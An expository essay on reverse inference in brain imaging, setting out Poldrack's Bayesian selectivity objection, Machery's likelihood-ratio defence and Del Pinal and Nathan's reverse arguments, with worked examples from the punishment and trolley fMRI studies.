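# Defences and Reformulations of Reverse Inference, from Brain Imaging to Neural Networks

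## Reverse inference and the selectivity objection

In cognitive neuroscience, reverse inference means concluding that a task engaged a certain mental process because a certain brain region became active during the task. For instance, pictures of frightened faces reliably activate the amygdala, so a researcher who finds the amygdala active in a new task may conclude that the task frightened people. Forward inference starts with a process assumed to be at work and predicts the activation it should produce. Researchers who study artificial neural networks also reason backwards when they assign a function to part of a network based on which inputs activate it.

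The main objection to reverse inference concerns selectivity, the degree to which a region's activation is confined to one process. Fear activates the amygdala, but *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, a methods primer, lists learning, surprise and attention as other triggers, so an active amygdala is weak evidence of fear. The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack gave this objection its standard form and quantified it in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006). Most later defences of reverse inference start from that article.

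### What a brain scan compares

*What Can Neuroimaging Tell Us About the Mind?* (Poldrack and Wagner, 2004) explains that signalling between neurons raises nearby blood flow and oxygenation. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects this change rather than the firing itself. Researchers then compare a target task, which should include the process of interest, with a control task, which should lack it. In one experiment the paper describes, people either judged whether a word named something alive or counted its syllables. The front part of the left inferior prefrontal cortex was more active during the judgments about meaning, and the rear part was more active during the counting. "Activation" in this literature means an increase of this kind in one condition relative to another.

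The comparison isolates a process only if the two tasks differ in nothing else. Neuroscientists call this the assumption of pure insertion, and Calzavarini and Cevolani note in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience* that it has drawn intense criticism. Tasks usually differ in several ways, some of which the experimenter never considered. The link from process to region is therefore somewhat uncertain even before anyone uses it to infer a process from activity in a region.

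### The three-step schema

Poldrack found the following argument all over the discussion sections of imaging papers, and counted his own papers among the offenders:

1. In this study, region Z was active during task A.
2. In earlier studies, region Z was active when process X was supposedly at work.
3. Therefore the activity in region Z shows that task A engages process X.

One of his examples is a study of revenge. For *The Neural Basis of Altruistic Punishment* (2004), de Quervain, Fischbacher and colleagues had pairs of strangers play a game for real money. Each player began with 10 money units. Player A could give all 10 to player B. The experimenters then quadrupled the gift, leaving B with 50, and B could return half or keep everything. If B kept everything, A had a minute to decide on a punishment, while the researchers scanned A's brain with positron emission tomography (PET), using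 radioactive water to track blood flow. In one condition, every punishment point cost B two units and cost A nothing. In another, the points were symbolic and nobody lost anything.

Among the 14 men in the analysis, effective punishment activated the dorsal striatum more than symbolic punishment did. Earlier studies had found activity in this region, deep in the brain, when people received rewards such as money, and also with cocaine and nicotine. De Quervain and colleagues concluded that people get satisfaction from punishing those who break social norms.

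There is a gap between the second step and the third, because the dorsal striatum also helps to connect information about rewards with the actions that obtain them. A symbolic punishment has no effect, so the extra activity might reflect the planning of an action with real consequences, whether or not they are pleasant. The study did have evidence beyond the location of the activity. Among the eleven men who punished to the maximum when punishing was free, those with stronger striatal activation also spent more on punishment when it cost them money. That pattern fits anticipated satisfaction well. Poldrack's other example had less evidence to support it. A team that scanned rats found more striatal activity during the suckling of pups than after cocaine, and concluded that suckling was more rewarding.

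The schema is deductively invalid because it has the form "if X, then Z; Z; therefore X", which logicians call affirming the consequent. Wet grass, for example, does not prove that it rained, because somebody may have left a sprinkler on. The argument would be valid if region Z were active *only* when process X was occurring. Poldrack and Wagner had already remarked in 2004 that few researchers would claim this for the regions they were writing about.

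Invalidity alone is a weak objection to reverse inference, since much good scientific reasoning is invalid in the same way. Doctors who diagnose an illness from its symptoms use what the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called abduction, the step from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would explain it. A reverse inference should be judged by how much the activation supports the conclusion, which is a question about probability.

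### The inference as a calculation

Write COG for the engagement of the process and ACT for activation of the region, and read the vertical bar as "given". Bayes' theorem then states:

P(COG | ACT) = P(ACT | COG) × P(COG) / [P(ACT | COG) × P(COG) + P(ACT | not COG) × P(not COG)]

P(COG) is the prior, the probability that the process is engaged before we take the activation into account. P(COG | ACT) is the posterior, the probability that the process is engaged given the activation, and it is the quantity we want from a reverse inference. P(ACT | COG) is the probability of the activation if the process is engaged, which is the likelihood of that hypothesis. P(ACT | not COG) is the probability of the activation if the process is not engaged, which is the likelihood of the opposite hypothesis, or the false-alarm rate.

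People often mistake the likelihood for the posterior. Calzavarini and Cevolani quote an illustration from the neuroscientist Tal Yarkoni. Suppose that hard working-memory tasks activate the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex 80% of the time. It does not follow that someone with activity there has an 80% chance of doing a working-memory task. If tasks involving pain or emotion also activate the region 80% of the time, the two likelihoods are equal and cancel out of the formula, so the posterior equals the prior.

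The theorem is easier to use in terms of odds, where a probability *p* becomes *p*/(1 − *p*):

posterior odds = prior odds × P(ACT | COG) / P(ACT | not COG)

The last fraction is the Bayes factor, which measures how far the activation should shift anyone's opinion, whatever they believed before. Poldrack follows a convention from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, in which a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, between 3 and 10 moderate, and above 10 strong.

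A region's selectivity affects the denominator of the fraction. A region that responds every time a process occurs is useless as a marker if it responds just as often to everything else, while one that responds to the process only one time in five can be an excellent marker if it hardly ever responds otherwise.

### Broca's area, counted

Poldrack put figures into the formula using BrainMap, a database that in September 2005 held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 published papers. He tested the familiar claim that activation in Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, implies language processing. His region of interest was a cube 20 mm wide, centred on a point that an earlier study had found active when people processed either the sounds or the meanings of words. BrainMap labels each comparison by the kind of mental function under study, so he could count how many language comparisons,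 and how many others, reported activation inside the cube.

| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Activation in the cube | 166 | 199 |
| No activation in the cube | 703 | 2,154 |
| Total | 869 | 2,353 |

The likelihood of activation given language is 166/869, or 0.191. The false-alarm rate is 199/2,353, or 0.085. Dividing the first by the second gives a Bayes factor of 2.3, which is weak evidence on Jeffreys's scale.

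The posterior depends on the prior. With a prior of 0.5, the activation raises the probability of language processing to 0.69. But researchers tend to use reverse inference when the task was not designed to engage the process in question, and Poldrack points out that the prior should be lower in such cases. With a prior of 0.2, the posterior is 0.36. Another natural choice of prior is the share of language studies in the database, which is 869 out of 3,222, or 0.27. The posterior is then 0.45, which can be read directly from the top row of the table, where 166 of the 365 comparisons with activation were language comparisons. With either of these lower priors, language processing is still less likely than not, even though an area known for language is active.

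Reaching a high posterior from a low prior requires great selectivity. Moving from 0.2 to 0.9 takes a Bayes factor of 36. With the likelihood fixed at 0.191, only about 12 of the 2,353 non-language comparisons could show activation, but Poldrack found 199 that did. A lack of activation in the cube is even less informative. Four fifths of the language comparisons showed no activation, and observing none would lower a prior of 0.5 only to 0.47.

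These figures are rough, and Poldrack presented them as a demonstration of the method. BrainMap's labels were coarse, such as "language", "memory" and "attention", while cognitive psychologists usually want to infer something much narrower. The labels also describe what a study was about, which may not cover every mental process the participants used. People who memorise a list of words are presumably using language, but a study of that kind labelled only "memory" would count as a false alarm. Poldrack also noted that biases in which studies enter the database might distort the estimates. The 0.085 is an average over whatever non-language experiments the database happened to contain, so a different mix of experiments would change the false-alarm rate, and therefore the Bayes factor, even if the brain worked in exactly the same way.

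### Smaller regions, and better ones

Poldrack repeated the count with cubes of other sizes around the same point. The Bayes factor was 4.5 for a cube 4 mm wide, 2.4 for 12 mm, 2.3 for 20 mm and 1.7 for 40 mm. From a prior of 0.5, the smallest cube gives a posterior of about 0.82 and the largest about 0.63. Smaller regions were more selective, and the evidence at 4 mm counts as moderate, but researchers seldom name regions that small. The part of the frontal lobe that many of them equate with Broca's area has about the volume of a 28 mm cube in one standard atlas, which puts it toward the weak end of the range. The 4 mm figure also probably deserves some caution, because a cube that small contains few of the published activations.

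Recent work on the insula, a fold of cortex beneath the frontal and temporal lobes, complicates the advice to infer from smaller regions. Kwon, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent and selective representations of pain, appetitive processes, aversive processes*, pooled scans of 540 people from 36 study contrasts. The contrasts covered pain, pleasant experiences, unpleasant experiences other than bodily pain, and cognitive control, which includes tasks such as holding items in working memory. Some zones of the insula were active in only one of these domains, but a zone toward the upper front, on both sides of the brain, was active in all four. A report that "the insula" was active is thus poor evidence for any one of them. Because the shared zone is small but has very little selectivity, a more precise location helps only if it falls in one of the selective zones.

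Regions differ considerably in selectivity, and the objection has always allowed that some reverse inferences are stronger than others. *What does it mean to understand language?* (2025) contrasts two extremes. The fusiform face area, on the underside of the brain, responds so specifically to faces that activity there during reading would be strong evidence that the reader had formed an image of a face. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, would be compatible with many unrelated processes. The article recommends using a standard test task to locate a selective region separately in each participant, because the region's exact position varies between brains.

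### What Poldrack conceded

Poldrack's 2006 article called reverse inference an imperfect tool that could suggest new hypotheses for later experiments to test, though the article is sometimes remembered as a ban. He had recommended the inference two years earlier, in an article with Wagner. That article discusses an old dispute over whether people can form lasting memories of words by repeating them without thinking about what they mean. In a 2001 experiment, activity in the rear part of the left inferior prefrontal cortex during rote repetition predicted which words people would later remember. Since many studies had tied that area to the processing of speech sounds, Poldrack and Wagner inferred that sound-based processing does contribute to new memories. They also warned that the neighbouring area, supposedly devoted to meaning, had been active during tasks meant to involve only sound.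 They considered reverse inference strongest when it supplied a hypothesis for the next experiment and weakest when it explained an unexpected activation after the fact.

Another of Poldrack's concessions concerns the prior. He wrote it as P(COG) for simplicity, but stated that it always depends on the task, so the full expression would be P(COG | TASK). A researcher can therefore strengthen a reverse inference by choosing a task that very probably engages the process, or by collecting behavioural evidence alongside the scans. His example is a study in which Joshua Greene and colleagues inferred emotion from the brain activity of people considering moral dilemmas. In up-close dilemmas, such as pushing a man off a bridge to save several others, people who called the act appropriate took longer to answer than those who called it inappropriate. In impersonal dilemmas the pattern was the opposite.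 Greene and colleagues took the delay as a sign of emotional conflict. If they were right, emotion was a more likely explanation even before anyone looked at the scans. However, response times are open to the same objection as activations because, as Poldrack notes, any inference from something observable to a hidden mental process depends on how many other processes could have produced the same observation.

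### Where a defender can intervene

Nearly every term in the calculation can be revised. Poldrack compares language with everything that is not language, whereas the philosopher Edouard Machery would compare the likelihood of the activation under language with its likelihood under a specific rival hypothesis. Other critics would take the probabilities from experiments using one kind of task, rather than from experiments of every sort. The estimates can improve too, and databases such as Neurosynth now draw them automatically from thousands of articles. "Region Z was active" leaves out much of what a scanner records, and a pattern of activity across many points, or across a whole network of regions, may be more selective than any single region. A defender can also keep the same evidence and conclude only that process X has become somewhat more probable, or that it is worth testing in an experiment.

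## Comparing two named processes by their likelihood ratio

In his 2014 defence of reverse inference, Machery asks only which of two named processes an activation supports more. He agrees that typical reverse inferences are fallacious and that there is no quick and easy fix. But he argues that the comparative form avoids the selectivity objection, since a region that responds to many processes may still respond much more often to one than to another.

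### The law of likelihood

Machery relies on a principle from the philosophy of statistics known as the law of likelihood. Evidence E supports hypothesis A over a competing hypothesis B if and only if E is more probable given A than given B:

P(E | A) > P(E | B)

The likelihood ratio, P(E | A) / P(E | B), measures how strongly E supports A over B. *BREAKING THE LAW! (of likelihood)* (2014), a post on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's blog Error Statistics, traces the comparative idea to Ian Hacking's work of 1965. Mayo rejects the law of likelihood, whose best-known defenders include the statistician Richard Royall. Philosophers call the view that likelihoods alone measure support "likelihoodism".

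Comparing processes by their likelihood ratio is attractive because people can agree on a likelihood while disagreeing about almost everything else. Tokhadze (2022), in *Likelihoodism and Guidance for Belief*, gives the example of the hypothesis that 25% of philosophy undergraduates are introverts. If it is true, a randomly chosen philosophy undergraduate has a 0.25 chance of being an introvert, and people can accept that figure whether they believe the hypothesis or find it absurd.

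Applied to brain imaging, the law turns the three-step schema into this argument:

1. The region is more likely to become active when a task engages process A than when it engages process B.
2. The region was active during this task.
3. Therefore the activity supports the hypothesis that the task engaged A over the hypothesis that it engaged B.

Given the law, the conclusion follows from the premises, but it is much weaker than "the task engaged A". The property that matters here is how well an activation discriminates between two particular processes, which McCaffrey and Machery (2016) call diagnosticity in *The reification objection to bottom-up cognitive ontology revision*. They contrast it with selectivity, which is how well an activation discriminates between the presence and absence of one process.

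In the punishment study by de Quervain and colleagues, the activity in the dorsal striatum could reflect either anticipated satisfaction or the planning of an action. To compare the two, a researcher would need to know how often the dorsal striatum is active in experiments on reward and in experiments on planning. If the rates were 60% and 15%, the activation would support satisfaction over planning by 4 to 1, and it would not matter that the region also responds to nicotine. If the rates were equal, the activation would not favour either explanation.

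### What "not engaged" contains

Poldrack's Bayes factor is also a likelihood ratio with the same numerator, P(ACT | A), but its denominator is the probability of activation if the task did not engage A. That probability depends on what the task engages instead, so "not A" alone does not determine it.

Suppose that the alternatives to A are B₁, B₂ and so on up to Bₙ, and that exactly one of them is true if A is false. The probability that A is false and the region is active is then the sum over the alternatives:

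P(ACT and not A) = P(ACT | B₁) × P(B₁) + … + P(ACT | Bₙ) × P(Bₙ)

Dividing both sides by P(not A) gives the false-alarm rate:

P(ACT | not A) = [P(ACT | B₁) × P(B₁) + … + P(ACT | Bₙ) × P(Bₙ)] / P(not A)

In *How pseudo-hypotheses defeat a non-Bayesian theory of evidence* (2016), the philosopher Colin Howson uses this formula against likelihoodists who admit "not A" as a hypothesis. He points out that a ratio with "not A" in the denominator depends on prior probabilities, which likelihoodists want to avoid. The false-alarm rate is an average of the alternatives' likelihoods, weighted by each alternative's share of the prior probability not assigned to A. Raising the prior for A and lowering the priors for all the alternatives in proportion leaves this average unchanged, but shifting probability from B₁ to B₂ changes it unless the two have equal likelihoods. The Bayes factor therefore depends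 on the priors for A's rivals but not on the prior for A.

In the Broca's area calculation, these weights came from the mix of experiments in the database. A likelihood ratio comparing language with memory would exclude experiments on emotion, no matter how many the database held.

### Three processes and one region

Suppose a task engages exactly one of three processes, all equally probable beforehand. The first activates a region 80% of the time, the second 20% and the third 80%. The region then becomes active.

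| Process | Prior | P(ACT \| process) | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.267 | 0.44 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.067 | 0.11 |
| C | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.267 | 0.44 |

The activation supports A over B by 4 to 1 and does not favour A over C. The false-alarm rate for A is the average of 0.2 and 0.8, or 0.5, so Poldrack's Bayes factor is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. This is weak evidence, and the posterior probability of A is only 0.44. Both 4 and 1.6 are correct, because the first compares A with B alone and the second compares A with B and C together.

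Changing the priors changes the Bayes factor for A but leaves the likelihood ratio of A to B at 4. If C starts with a probability of 0.8, and A and B with 0.1 each, the Bayes factor for A falls to 1.1 and its posterior probability is 0.11. If C starts with 0.1, and A and B with 0.45 each, the Bayes factor is 2.6 and the posterior is 0.68.

A selective region can also fail to discriminate between two particular processes. Suppose C accounts for 5% of the prior probability outside A, and the other 95% belongs to processes that activate the region 1% of the time. The false-alarm rate is then about 0.05 and the Bayes factor for A is about 16, which is strong evidence on Jeffreys's scale. But the activation cannot separate A from C, so it does not help a researcher who is trying to decide between them.

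Machery is therefore right that a region with poor selectivity can still support a good comparison, though not every such region does. For instance, Kwon and colleagues found a zone of the insula that was active in all four of their domains. That zone helps to decide between pain and cognitive control only if one activates it considerably more often than the other.

### Where the likelihoods come from

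Machery considers five objections to treating reverse inference in this way, one of which is that the method cannot be applied. In Tokhadze's example, the likelihood follows from the hypothesis about introverts itself. But the hypothesis that a task frightened people does not imply any particular probability of amygdala activity, so researchers have to estimate it from earlier experiments in which they assumed that fear was at work. These estimates are forward inferences, so they rest on the questionable assumption of pure insertion. Roskies (2025), in *Inference in Neuroimaging and the Problem of Cognitive Ontology*, argues that critics have been too harsh on reverse inference and that forward inference is even more problematic than neuroscientists had recognised. If so, the problem affects the likelihoods for both of the processes being compared.

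A likelihoodist can reply that a comparison does not require exact figures. In a doctoral thesis on evidence, Huang recommends the law of likelihood for poorly specified settings, where people can compare likelihoods only imprecisely. Huang applies it to historical linguistics, where scholars reconstruct the sounds of lost languages but cannot assign a number to each reconstruction. In imaging, a researcher might know only that A activates a region between 60% and 90% of the time and B between 10% and 30%. The likelihood ratio then lies between 2 and 9, so activation of the region favours A over B, though the support could be weak or moderate.

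This answers the complaint about precision, but a likelihood ratio also depends on how the study was done. The geneticist and statistician Anthony Edwards, whom Howson quotes, restricted his version of the law to comparisons "within the framework of a statistical model". The restriction matters in imaging because "the region was active" usually means that a measured increase passed a statistical threshold, which is more likely in a larger study. Suppose that A raises the signal strongly and B raises it slightly, so that a study detects A's effect 80% of the time and B's 20% of the time at a threshold of 0.001. In a simple model with normally distributed errors, a study with four times as many participants would detect A's effect almost always and B's 92% of the time. The likelihood ratio would fall from 4 to 1.1, even though A and B affect the brain exactly as before.

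A ratio from small published studies may therefore be quite wrong for a large new one. Researchers can reduce the problem by using the size of the increase as evidence, instead of only whether it passed the threshold. Both likelihoods must also come from studies with similar numbers of participants and similar thresholds. The objection does not rule out the method in general, but it is a serious obstacle whenever the only available evidence is a list of reported activations.

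### Whether a comparison is what researchers want

Another objection is that cognitive neuroscientists are not interested in comparative conclusions. De Quervain and colleagues wrote that people get satisfaction from punishing, not that their scans favoured satisfaction over planning. Weiskopf, in *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind*, likewise requires a reverse inference to support one process "to the exclusion of other cognitive processes". When a region serves many processes, its activation shows with some probability that at least one of them was at work, but Weiskopf denies that this lets us single out any of them. Evidence that favours A over B does not meet Weiskopf's requirement, since A and C are tied.

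Many experiments are run because two explanations compete. Henson (2006), writing alongside Poldrack, recommended using different patterns of brain activity to distinguish between competing cognitive theories. Henson called this forward inference, but its purpose is plainly comparative. A dispute about a finding often becomes comparative too, even if the original paper stated its conclusion without mentioning an alternative. Someone who doubts that revenge is satisfying will usually offer another explanation of the striatal activity, and the likelihood ratio is then the right measure of how strongly the activity supports one explanation over the other.

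The objection is therefore correct about many published conclusions, and defenders of the comparative method have to ask researchers to change them. Researchers could claim that the activation they observed supports satisfaction over planning, and leave open whether the participants were satisfied. That claim would be justified, but it is weaker than what most of these papers' titles suggest.

Negative hypotheses are harder to accommodate. A researcher may ask whether a moral judgment involved emotion at all, which makes "no emotion" the rival hypothesis. The denominator is then Poldrack's false-alarm rate, which contains priors. Tokhadze calls such hypotheses composite, because they combine several specific alternatives, and limits the argument about belief to simple ones.

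A likelihoodist can replace the negation with a specific rival account, such as that people reached the judgment by applying a memorised rule. This works if the other side believes that account, but not if they merely doubt that emotion was involved, because evidence against one version of "no emotion" does not rule out the others. Researchers who want to know whether emotion was involved at all need the weighted average over those versions, and should state the weights.

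The same difficulty affects hypotheses that look positive. "The task engaged memory" covers recognising a face, recalling a list and holding a number in mind, which may activate a region at quite different rates. P(ACT | memory) is therefore an average, weighted by how often researchers have studied each kind of memory. Comparing memory with a named rival removes the weights on unrelated processes, but not the weights on the different processes that each name covers. The likelihood ratio avoids these weights only if each named process is specific enough to have a single likelihood.

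### From support to belief

Machery also considers whether the method would confuse its users. *Who's Afraid of the Base-Rate Fallacy?* (Dethier, 2025) describes a disease that affects one person in a thousand and a test that is wrong 5% of the time for both the sick and the healthy. A positive result supports disease over health by 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1, but a randomly chosen person who tests positive has only about a 1.9% chance of being ill. Many people given problems of this kind answer 95%. A neuroscientist who reads that an activation favours A over B by 4 to 1 could similarly conclude that A has a probability of 80%, when in the three-process example it is 44%.

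But Bayesian reports are already easy to misread in the same way. Coraci and Cevolani (2022), in *L'analisi bayesiana dell'inferenza inversa in neuroscienza*, criticise the widespread use of flat priors, which treat the hypotheses as equally probable. They argue that flat priors blur the difference between how probable a hypothesis is and how much the evidence supports it, and reduce the Bayesian analysis to a likelihoodist one. With a prior of 0.5, the prior odds are 1 and the posterior is the Bayes factor divided by one plus the Bayes factor. A Bayes factor of 1.6 therefore gives a posterior of 0.62, which adds no information but looks like a considered estimate of how probable the process is. A likelihood ratio printed beside the name of the rival process is probably harder to misread.

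The last of Machery's five objections is that a Bayesian analysis would be better because it gives the probability people want. Calzavarini and Cevolani describe his proposal as a way to avoid the difficulty of assessing priors. Tokhadze quotes the philosopher Elliott Sober's advice to be a Bayesian when empirical evidence supports the priors, and otherwise to ask only which hypothesis the evidence favours. The disease has a known frequency, so refusing to use it would be perverse. Dethier shows that even the founders of classical statistics, who avoided priors elsewhere, accepted them in such cases. Nobody has a comparable figure for how often tasks like the punishment game produce satisfaction. The share of published studies that concern reward would be a strange basis for one, because it reflects researchers' interests.

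Without a prior, however, the likelihood ratio does not tell anyone what to believe. Royall himself separated three questions: what the evidence supports, what to believe, and what to do. Likelihoods alone answer only the question about support. Tokhadze tries to go a little further with the ratio form of Bayes' theorem:

P(A | ACT) / P(B | ACT) = P(A) / P(B) × P(ACT | A) / P(ACT | B)

The formula requires a judgment of how plausible A is relative to B, but it does not require a separate probability for either, and it does not involve C. If the likelihood ratio is 4, A is now more probable than B unless B was at least four times as probable beforehand. A researcher who initially considered A and B roughly equally plausible can therefore conclude that A is now about four times as probable as B. Tokhadze argues that such comparative beliefs are rational even when there is no objective basis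 for a full set of priors.

A single comparison is useful, but it is much better at discrediting the less favoured process than at establishing the favoured one. Suppose that A and B were equally plausible at the start and cannot both be true. After an activation that favours A by 4 to 1, the probability of B can be at most 0.2, because A is four times as probable and the two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. Further rivals can only lower B's probability. A's probability has no corresponding minimum. It is 0.8 if there are no other candidates, 0.44 with C in the example, and close to zero if some unexamined process is overwhelmingly likely. Hacking's 1965 rule, which Error Statistics quotes, has the same emphasis, since it is a rule for rejecting a hypothesis when some rival is much better supported.

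How large the ratio must be to count as strong evidence is a matter of convention. Tokhadze mentions a common threshold of 8 but warns against attaching much significance to it. A ratio of 4 falls below that threshold. Two activations that each favour A by 4 to 1 would together favour it by 16 to 1, but only if they are independent given each process. Regions in the same scan often become active together, so the combined ratio will usually be lower.

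### Rivals that nobody named

The lack of a minimum for A matters because the process at work may not be among those compared. Calzavarini and Cevolani connect this worry with an old objection to accepting the best available explanation, that scientists may believe "the best of a bad lot". They report that Yarkoni raised this objection to a study that compared pain with only three other groups of terms.

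Critics of the law of likelihood press a more extreme version, in which somebody invents a rival hypothesis to fit the data. Howson imagines the hypothesis that Santa willed the exact outcome of 100 coin flips. It gives the observed sequence a probability of 1, whereas a fair coin gives it a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, so the likelihood ratio favours Santa by about 10³⁰ to 1. Howson considers this case fatal to likelihoodism. Royall's example is a card drawn from a shuffled pack. If it is the ace of diamonds, the likelihood ratio favours a trick pack of 52 aces of diamonds over a normal pack by 52 to 1. Royall accepted that the card is strong evidence for the trick pack, and thought we remain unconvinced because the trick pack was so improbable to begin with.

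These examples overstate the threat to reverse inference, because a single activation is coarse evidence. An invented process can at most activate the region every time, so its likelihood ratio against a process that activates the region 80% of the time is only 1/0.8, or 1.25 to 1. Against language in Poldrack's cube, where the likelihood was 0.191, the ratio would be about 5 to 1. More detailed evidence allows much larger ratios, since a hypothesis invented to fit an exact pattern across thousands of points could have a far higher likelihood than any serious theory.

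A more practical danger is that a researcher can choose a reasonable rival selectively. Suppose a researcher favours A, sees the activation and then looks for a rival to compare with A. Choosing B gives a ratio of 4, and choosing C gives a ratio of 1. Error Statistics' *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* objects that the law does not require anyone to name the rival in advance, and that the ratio is the same whether the hypothesis came before or after the data. Royall's appeal to low priors does not help here, because the problem is that the comparison with C is left out, and B need not be implausible for that to happen.

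Researchers can reduce this problem without abandoning the law by naming the rivals before they scan anyone, and by including every process that they know often activates the region. A result that favours A over all of these rivals is much more informative than one that favours A over a convenient rival. However, no rule can guarantee that the list is complete. Coraci, Douven and Cevolani (2024), in *Inference to the best neuroscientific explanation*, treat reverse inference as an inference to the best explanation and conclude that its warrant has to be judged case by case. It seems right to judge the list of rivals the same way, because it is more complete for a well-studied task than for a new one.

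### Processes that occur together

Real tasks engage many processes at once, but so far we have assumed that a task engages one process or the other. A man who punishes a cheat might both plan his action and look forward to the result, in which case it would be wrong to ask whether the task engaged satisfaction or planning.

Suppose a task is equally likely to engage A alone, B alone, both or neither. When engaged, A activates the region 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, independently of each other, and nothing else activates it. If both are engaged, the region stays inactive only when both fail to activate it, with probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The likelihoods of activation are therefore 0.8 for A alone, 0.2 for B alone, 0.84 for both and 0 for neither.

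When the region becomes active, the likelihood ratio still favours A alone over B alone by 4 to 1. The probability that the task engaged A rises from 0.5 to 0.89, but the probability that it engaged B also rises, from 0.5 to 0.57. The maximum of 0.2 no longer applies to B, because it held only for hypotheses that cannot both be true. The activation also hardly distinguishes A alone from A together with B, since their likelihood ratio is only 0.84/0.8, or 1.05.

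The likelihood ratio can change if the hypotheses are loosely worded. "The task engaged B" does not specify whether the task also engaged A. Suppose the probability of activation is 0.8 when a task engages only A, 0.2 when it engages only B, and 0.84 when it engages both. If half of the tasks that engage each process also engage the other, the probability of activation is 0.82 given A (the average of 0.8 and 0.84) and 0.52 given B (the average of 0.2 and 0.84). The likelihood ratio is then 1.6, instead of 4 when only one process is engaged. Estimates from past experiments are likely to have this problem, because experiments that researchers classify under one process usually involve others.

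To avoid this problem, researchers have to compare complete descriptions, such as "A without B" and "A with B", rather than single processes. Each added process doubles the number of descriptions, so ten processes give 1,024. Most will be implausible for any particular task, but deciding which are plausible requires a theory of how people perform that task.

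## Using activation to choose between theories of a task

Psychologists often have rival theories of how people perform a task, each involving different mental processes. Activation that bears on just one of these processes may help researchers choose between the theories. Del Pinal and Nathan (2013), in *There and Up Again*, call this use of reverse inference a "reverse argument" and defend it as one of the main ways brain imaging can contribute to psychology.

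### The steps of a reverse argument

A reverse argument starts from a regularity in behaviour. For example, most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push someone into its path to save the same five. Del Pinal and Nathan agree with critics that scans rarely confirm such a regularity or make it more precise. They think scans can help to explain it, in four steps:

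1. According to theory M, people perform the task partly by means of a sub-process m. A rival theory, M*, does not require m.
2. Earlier studies link m to activation of a certain region.
3. The region is active during the task.
4. Therefore the task probably engaged m, which favours M over M*.

The argument is stronger if M* requires a sub-process of its own and the region linked to that sub-process stays inactive. Del Pinal and Nathan call the links in step 2 "bridge laws". Without them, a purely psychological theory implies nothing about brain scans.

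### The trolley experiments

Del Pinal and Nathan's main example is *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (2001), by Greene, Sommerville and colleagues. The example concerns two explanations of why people refuse to push one person to their death to save several others. Both assume that people generally try to minimise deaths. On the emotional theory, the thought of pushing someone provokes fear, distress or disgust, which blocks the calculation of how to minimise deaths. On the rule theory, people also follow a rule against using a person directly as a means. They may find the thought of pushing upsetting too, but this is a side effect and does not determine their judgment.

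Greene and colleagues had a reason to doubt the rule theory before they scanned anyone. In one variant of the dilemma, the side track loops back to the five people, so a diverted trolley would still kill them unless the body of the person on the loop stopped it. Most people still approve of diverting the trolley, even though this uses that person as a means.

The team ran two experiments, each with nine undergraduates, who considered 60 dilemmas in an fMRI scanner. Participants read each dilemma at their own pace, with a limit of 46 seconds, and pressed a button to judge the proposed action appropriate or inappropriate. Some dilemmas were not moral, such as whether to travel by bus or train. Two coders classed a moral dilemma as "personal" if the action would seriously injure a particular person or group and the harm did not come from deflecting an existing threat. They classed pushing the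 man and throwing people off a sinking lifeboat as personal, and diverting the trolley and keeping the money from a lost wallet as impersonal.

The medial frontal gyrus, the posterior cingulate gyrus and the angular gyrus were more active during personal dilemmas than during the others. Earlier studies had linked all three areas to emotion. Two areas linked to working memory, the right middle frontal gyrus and part of the parietal lobe, were less active during personal dilemmas. The second experiment gave nearly the same results, except that the middle frontal gyrus no longer showed a difference.

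Del Pinal and Nathan think these results favour the emotional theory both because the personal dilemmas activated areas for emotion and because they did not activate areas for applying rules. But their summary is more favourable to that theory than the original results are. They list the amygdala among the active areas, but Greene and colleagues did not report activity there. They also cite the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex as an area for reasoning, but the result for that area failed to replicate. The reduction in parietal activity did replicate, but the rule theory can probably explain that reduction, because applying a simple prohibition may need less working memory than a calculation about lives.

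### How support weakens between region and theory

Suppose that a region is active 60% of the time when a task engages m and 20% of the time when it does not. Activation then supports the engagement of m by 3 to 1. Suppose also that M requires m, while M* makes it 50% likely. The probabilities of activation under the two theories are:

P(ACT | M) = 0.6

P(ACT | M*) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4

The likelihood ratio for the theories is therefore only 1.5, half the ratio for the sub-process.

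This calculation assumes that once we know whether the task engaged m, learning which theory is true does not change the probability of activation. The assumption can easily fail. Suppose that people who apply the rule against using others first picture the scene in detail, and that picturing scenes also activates the region. If the region were active 50% of the time under the rule theory even without emotion, P(ACT | M*) would rise to 0.55 and the ratio would fall to 1.09. The assumption can also fail in M's favour, for instance if M predicts stronger emotion than M*, and stronger emotion activates the region more often.

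A more selective region can raise the ratio for the theories to at most 1/*q*, where *q* is the probability of m under M*. This limit holds even if the region is active only when a task engages m.

| Probability of m under M* | Ratio with the region above | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.11 |

Del Pinal and Nathan point out that *q* is below 1 whenever M* does not require m. This guarantees some support for M, but possibly very little. Almost anyone, including people who believe the rule theory, would expect the thought of pushing a man to his death to be upsetting. If *q* is about 0.9, signs of emotion in the brain hardly favour the emotional theory, however selective the region.

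Del Pinal and Nathan argue that reverse arguments often work best early in a field's development, because rival theories then tend to involve very different processes. As theories improve, their processes rely on overlapping regions. Another reason is that a rule theorist who adds emotion to the theory raises *q*, which lowers the limit of 1/*q*.

### Evidence that emotion changes the judgment

The trolley argument therefore needs evidence that emotion affects the judgment and does not merely accompany it. Greene and colleagues originally relied on the finding, which Poldrack later cited, that people took longer to approve of personal harms than to reject them.

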